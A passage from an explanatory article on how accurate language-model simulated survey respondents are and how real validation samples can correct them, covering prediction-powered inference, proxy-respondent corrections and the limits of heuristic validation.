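The first part comes from the bias and the second from chance, and only the second shrinks as *m* grows. The typical error is 9.4 points with 100 simulated respondents, 8.2 with 1,000 and 8.0 with a million. The usual margin of error, which ignores bias, falls much faster, from about 10 points to 3 to 0.1. A company that ran the model a million times could therefore report 58%, plus or minus 0.1 points, when the truth is 50%.

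A random sample of *n* real people has no bias if everyone answers, so its average squared error is 0.25/*n*. This equals 0.08² when *n* is about 39, so the model is about as accurate as a random sample of 39 people, however many answers it generates. A model with a bias of 4 points would match a random sample of 156, and one with a bias of 2 points would match a sample of 625. Real polls have biases of their own because many people refuse to take part, so the model would compare better with an actual poll.

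In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) estimate a model's bias on a new question from questions that people have already answered. They calculate an interval around the model's average answer to each of these questions and check how often it contains the human average. With few simulated answers, the interval is wide and nearly always contains the human average, but it narrows as they add more and often misses. They find the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still contains the human average for about 95% of questions, and convert that number into an equivalent number of people.

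Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from a Pew Research Center panel. The best, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, which the models had to answer as pupils would, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. Because the interval has to work for 95% of questions, these figures mostly reflect the questions on which a model does worst. The strongest current models may do better, but newer models did not always score higher in this test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came third on the opinion questions, ahead of GPT-5 mini.

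### Correcting human proxies

Medical researchers have a version of this problem when they compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. Relatives have to answer for patients who have died, while healthy people answer for themselves. Suppose 40% of each group once worked with solvents, half of the patients have died, and relatives fail to mention one exposure in four. The reported rate will be 35% for patients and 40% for healthy people, so solvents will seem to protect against the disease.

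Walker, Velema and Robins addressed studies of this kind in *Analysis of case-control data derived in part from proxy respondents* (1988). One remedy is to interview the relatives of some people who can still answer for themselves. If 40% of those people report an exposure and their relatives report it for only 30%, the researchers can divide the relatives' figure for the dead patients by 0.75. This assumes that relatives of the living and relatives of the dead forget equally often, which nobody can check directly.

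Until 1997, the US National Health Interview Survey let one adult answer for others in the household. Average body mass index in the survey rose suddenly between 1996 and 1997, when this practice ended. Reither and Utz (2009), in *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey*, suspected that the rise occurred because proxies had been understating weight rather than because Americans had suddenly gained it.

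They combined data on about 1.7 million adults from 1976 to 2002. Proxies had supplied about 31% of the reports up to 1996. Proxies and self-reporters gave similar heights, but the weights differed. The table shows the average proxy-reported weight minus the average self-reported weight, in pounds, before and after adjustment for age, period, marital status, work and education:

| Group | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
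|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Non-Black women | −6.2 | −5.3 |
| Black men | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Black women | −10.2 | −7.2 |

Reither and Utz then added the estimated shortfall back to each proxy-reported weight. The amount depended on the person's race and sex, the period, and, where they mattered, characteristics such as marital status and education. The period mattered because the shortfall among non-Black women was about 3.5 pounds larger in 1993 to 1996 than in 1976 to 1984. A correction estimated in the 1970s and never updated would have been much too small for these women by the mid-1990s.

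The correction removed most of the sudden rise. This is good evidence for the correction, because Reither and Utz had estimated it from the years before the rise. They had no pairs of reports about the same person, so some of the gap between proxy reports and self-reports could be a real difference in weight between people who were at home and those who were out. The survey also changed in other ways in 1997. But average BMI among self-reporters rose smoothly throughout, which suggests that the end of proxy reporting caused most of the sudden rise.

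Even the corrected figures were too low compared with those from another national survey, which examined people instead of asking them, and the gap grew after 1980. People understate their own weight too, so correcting proxy answers with self-reports can only make them as accurate as self-reports. The same limit applies to a language model's answers when researchers correct them with self-reports.

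### The correction formula

The current method for combining model answers with real ones is called prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its basic formula for an average is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976:

corrected figure = model's average for everyone + average of (real answer − model's answer) in the validation sample

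Suppose the model predicts that 70% of a city's residents would say yes to a question. Researchers ask a random sample of 400 residents, and 58% say yes. The model predicted 71% for the same 400 people, which is 13 points too high, so the corrected figure for the city is 70 − 13 = 57%.

The formula can also start from the real answers:

corrected figure = real average in the validation sample − *w* × (model's average for that sample − model's average for everyone)

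With a weight *w* of 1, this is 58 − (71 − 70), or 57% again. The model contributes only the one-point difference in brackets, which suggests that the 400 people are slightly more likely to say yes than the whole city. If the model's predictions were ten points higher for everyone, the bracket would be 81 − 80 and the result would not change. The overall level of the estimate therefore comes from the real answers, and the model only helps to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the city.

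Removing the model's bias is not useful by itself, because the 400 people's answers would have given an unbiased estimate, 58%, without the model. The model helps only if it makes the estimate more precise.

### How much precision the model adds

The gain depends on *r*, the correlation between the model's answers and people's own. If researchers have far more model answers than real ones and choose the best weight, *n* people are worth about

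*n* / (1 − *r*²)

The best weight is *r* times the standard deviation of the real answers, divided by the standard deviation of the model's answers, so a model that predicts individuals badly gets little weight. Wang's regression on European data predicted individuals better than simulated respondents did, so by this formula it would also add more precision.

The table shows what 400 real people are worth at three correlations. The first, 0.28, is Gemini's figure for the simulated Europeans, and the last, 0.64, is the figure for the digital twins built from interviews and surveys. The column for full weight, where *w* is 1, assumes that the model's answers vary as much as people's:

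| Correlation | Gain with the best weight | 400 people are worth, best weight | 400 people are worth, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 8.5% | 434 | 278 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 533 | 400 |
| 0.64 | 69% | 678 | 556 |

When *r* is 0.28, giving the model full weight is worse than using the 400 people alone. Full weight helps only when *r* is above 0.5, as with spouses who repeat their own preferences.

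These gains are smaller than they sound. A sample of 400 with 58% saying yes has a margin of error of 4.8 points. Adding the model's answers reduces it to 4.6 points if their correlation with the real answers is 0.28, and to 3.7 points if it is 0.64.

A better model can't raise the gain much if the profiles contain little information. The 31 facts about each European explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, so even a perfect model given only those facts would make a sample of 400 people as informative as one of about 495, a gain of 24%.

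The twins' 69% gain has a different limitation, the amount of data it requires. A city can get its residents' ages and education from a census, but to use twins it would need a two-hour interview and several surveys from everyone the model answers for. With only as many twins as people in the validation sample, the gain would be 26%. Twins make most sense for an organisation that already has detailed information about a large panel and wants to ask only some of its members a new question.

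### Results from real surveys

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on three questions from American surveys: what people had eaten in the past day, how their standard of living compared with their parents' at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions. They used four fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini, and validation samples of 100 people.

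They generated the simulated answers in four ways. Error here is the distance from the full survey's average, as a percentage of that average, and a gain of 5% means that 100 people are worth 105:

| How the model answered | Error without correction | Error with the best weight | Gain with the best weight | Gain with full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% | −32.3% |
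| From a description based on the person's past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% | −36.5% |
| After training on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | −37.4% |
| After training on another set of surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% | −42.7% |

Without correction, all four methods were less accurate on average than a crude baseline, which had an error of 24.1%. The baseline used people's answers from the previous day for the food question and random answers for the other two.

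Krsteski and colleagues summarise their results as an error below 5% and a gain of up to 14%. The average error was below 5% for three of the four methods. The 14% gain was the single best result, for the food question with descriptions based on past answers, and average gains were between 1% and 7%. The procedure also gave the model little weight, about 0.15 on food, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court. The corrected estimate for the Supreme Court question therefore came almost entirely from the answers of 100 real people.

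With full weight, the errors ranged from 7% to 19%. Full weight is also unbiased in theory, so the extra error was probably due to chance, which matters a good deal in samples of 100. Using full weight lost about a third or more of the value of the real answers.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 real answers to the food question between training a model and correcting it. The error was smallest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. Researchers can't use the same answers for both, because a model will look more accurate on people whose answers it was trained on, so the correction will be too small.

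Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found similarly small gains in a larger test. They applied the method to 37 questions from the General Social Survey, mostly about opinions, and 46 from the National Health Interview Survey, using demographic data on more than three million Americans from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The best language model raised the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for the opinion survey and 2.6% for the health survey. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys raised it more, by 7.5% and 12.2%.

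The 2022 General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents, so the language model was worth about 100 extra interviews and the conventional model about 270. That could be good value, because predictions cost much less than interviews. The gains varied a lot by question, reaching around 35% for people's ratings of their own health and for some physical limitations, which depend heavily on facts such as age.

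The method was less useful for measuring differences between groups. In the opinion survey, even the conventional model improved the estimated difference between men and women only as much as surveying 1.3% more people would have. A model may help to predict opinions in general but be little help in predicting how men and women differ after accounting for education, age and race.

Language models still have an advantage on new questions. GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's self-rated health correlated at 0.44 with their actual answers. Wei and Zhu's conventional model reached only 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and needed about 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini. With 5,000, it reached 0.49. But demographics are unusually informative about health, so language models may not have the same advantage on a new question about politics.

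There is no standard size for a validation sample. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists factors that affect the size needed, including the response rate, how much answers vary, and which subgroup the researcher wants to know about. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), Ye and Yoganarasimhan study how to divide real respondents among a survey's questions before collecting any answers. Questions need more respondents when the model's errors vary widely from person to person, because those errors are harder to correct than a constant one, such as always being ten points too high.

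### Why passing a test is not enough

Many researchers compare a model's answers with real ones and, if the two look alike, use the model without correction on questions people haven't been asked. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and contrast it with statistical calibration, which uses real answers to correct each estimate. They note that heuristic validation takes many forms, such as checking whether a model reproduces the direction of known effects, whether readers can tell its answers from people's, or whether experts find its answers plausible.

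The first problem is that a model may have seen the test questions in training. Researchers can avoid this by using only models whose training data is public, or only studies published after the model's training ended, but companies usually don't release the training data of the largest commercial models.

The other problem remains even when the model has never seen the questions and rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Democrats or Republicans give more to charity, and the model slightly overstates one party's donations and understates the other's. The model's overall average can be exactly right even though its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong.

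Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but an analysis that used those labels had a bias of about 30%. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

A researcher who uses a model's answers without correction needs to know that the model's errors don't distort the quantity under study. Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who could be confident of that would no longer need the simulation. This is a strong argument against basing a published finding on simulated answers because they resemble real ones. It is a much weaker argument against using simulations to find a confusing question or choose which experiment to run, because real participants will still provide the result.

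Calibration has a similar difficulty, because researchers with enough real answers to measure the model's bias reliably may already have enough to answer their question. In an experiment by Broska and colleagues that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 real ones, a gain of about 13%. Hullman and colleagues think the extra effort is more worthwhile when precision is valuable and participants are expensive, as in studies of health treatments.

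The correction also changes only totals and other estimates, not the simulated answers themselves. Knowing that the model's figure is 13 points too high doesn't show which simulated residents should have said no. So the correction wouldn't help a doctor decide what one patient wants or a researcher repair a quotation from a simulated interview.

### When the validation sample leaves people out

The correction assumes that the people in the validation sample are like the people the model answers for. If a group is missing from the sample, the researcher must assume that the model makes the same error about that group as about everyone else. The evidence on simulated Republicans, older people and non-binary people gives little reason to expect that.

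Suppose 70% of a city's residents own their homes and 30% rent. A model predicts that 60% of each group support a plan. The city surveys only homeowners and finds that 50% support it, so it subtracts ten points from the model's figure for both groups and reports 50% for the whole city. If 80% of renters support the plan, the true figure for the city is 59%, so the correction increases the error from one point to nine. The model's figure for renters was already 20 points too low, and the correction makes it 30 points too low.

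The margin of error would not show that the figure is wrong, because it reflects only the variation among the homeowners who answered. Surveying more homeowners would shrink the margin and make the wrong figure look more certain.

If the sample includes too few tenants, researchers can give the tenants' answers more weight, but no weighting can help if it includes none. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues for validation samples that don't match the population, such as a group of students. The method works if the researchers have correctly modelled either who takes part or how people answer.

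Even a representative sample can produce a bad correction for a subgroup. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the food survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined. For men it fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A single correction adjusts every group's estimate by the same rule, so it can make the estimate worse for a group for which the model was already fairly accurate. Krsteski and colleagues also warn that sparse or unrepresentative real answers can pull the estimates towards the majority and leave minorities' answers wrong.

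The obvious solution is to correct the model's answers separately for each group, which requires enough real respondents from each. A group that makes up 5% of a sample of 400 has only 20 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 22 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 384 respondents from the group without a model, 354 with a model whose answers have a correlation of 0.28 with theirs, and 227 with a model whose correlation is 0.64. The model might predict that group less well than others, which would make the saving smaller.

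People who never answer surveys are the hardest to include. Wei and Zhu note that the method does not by itself correct for non-response, so if the validation sample and the model miss the same people, the estimate will too. Researchers may do better to spend money reaching a few of these people than enlarging the sample of willing respondents. In El Salvador, repeated attempts to reach people noticeably changed the results on young men's work.
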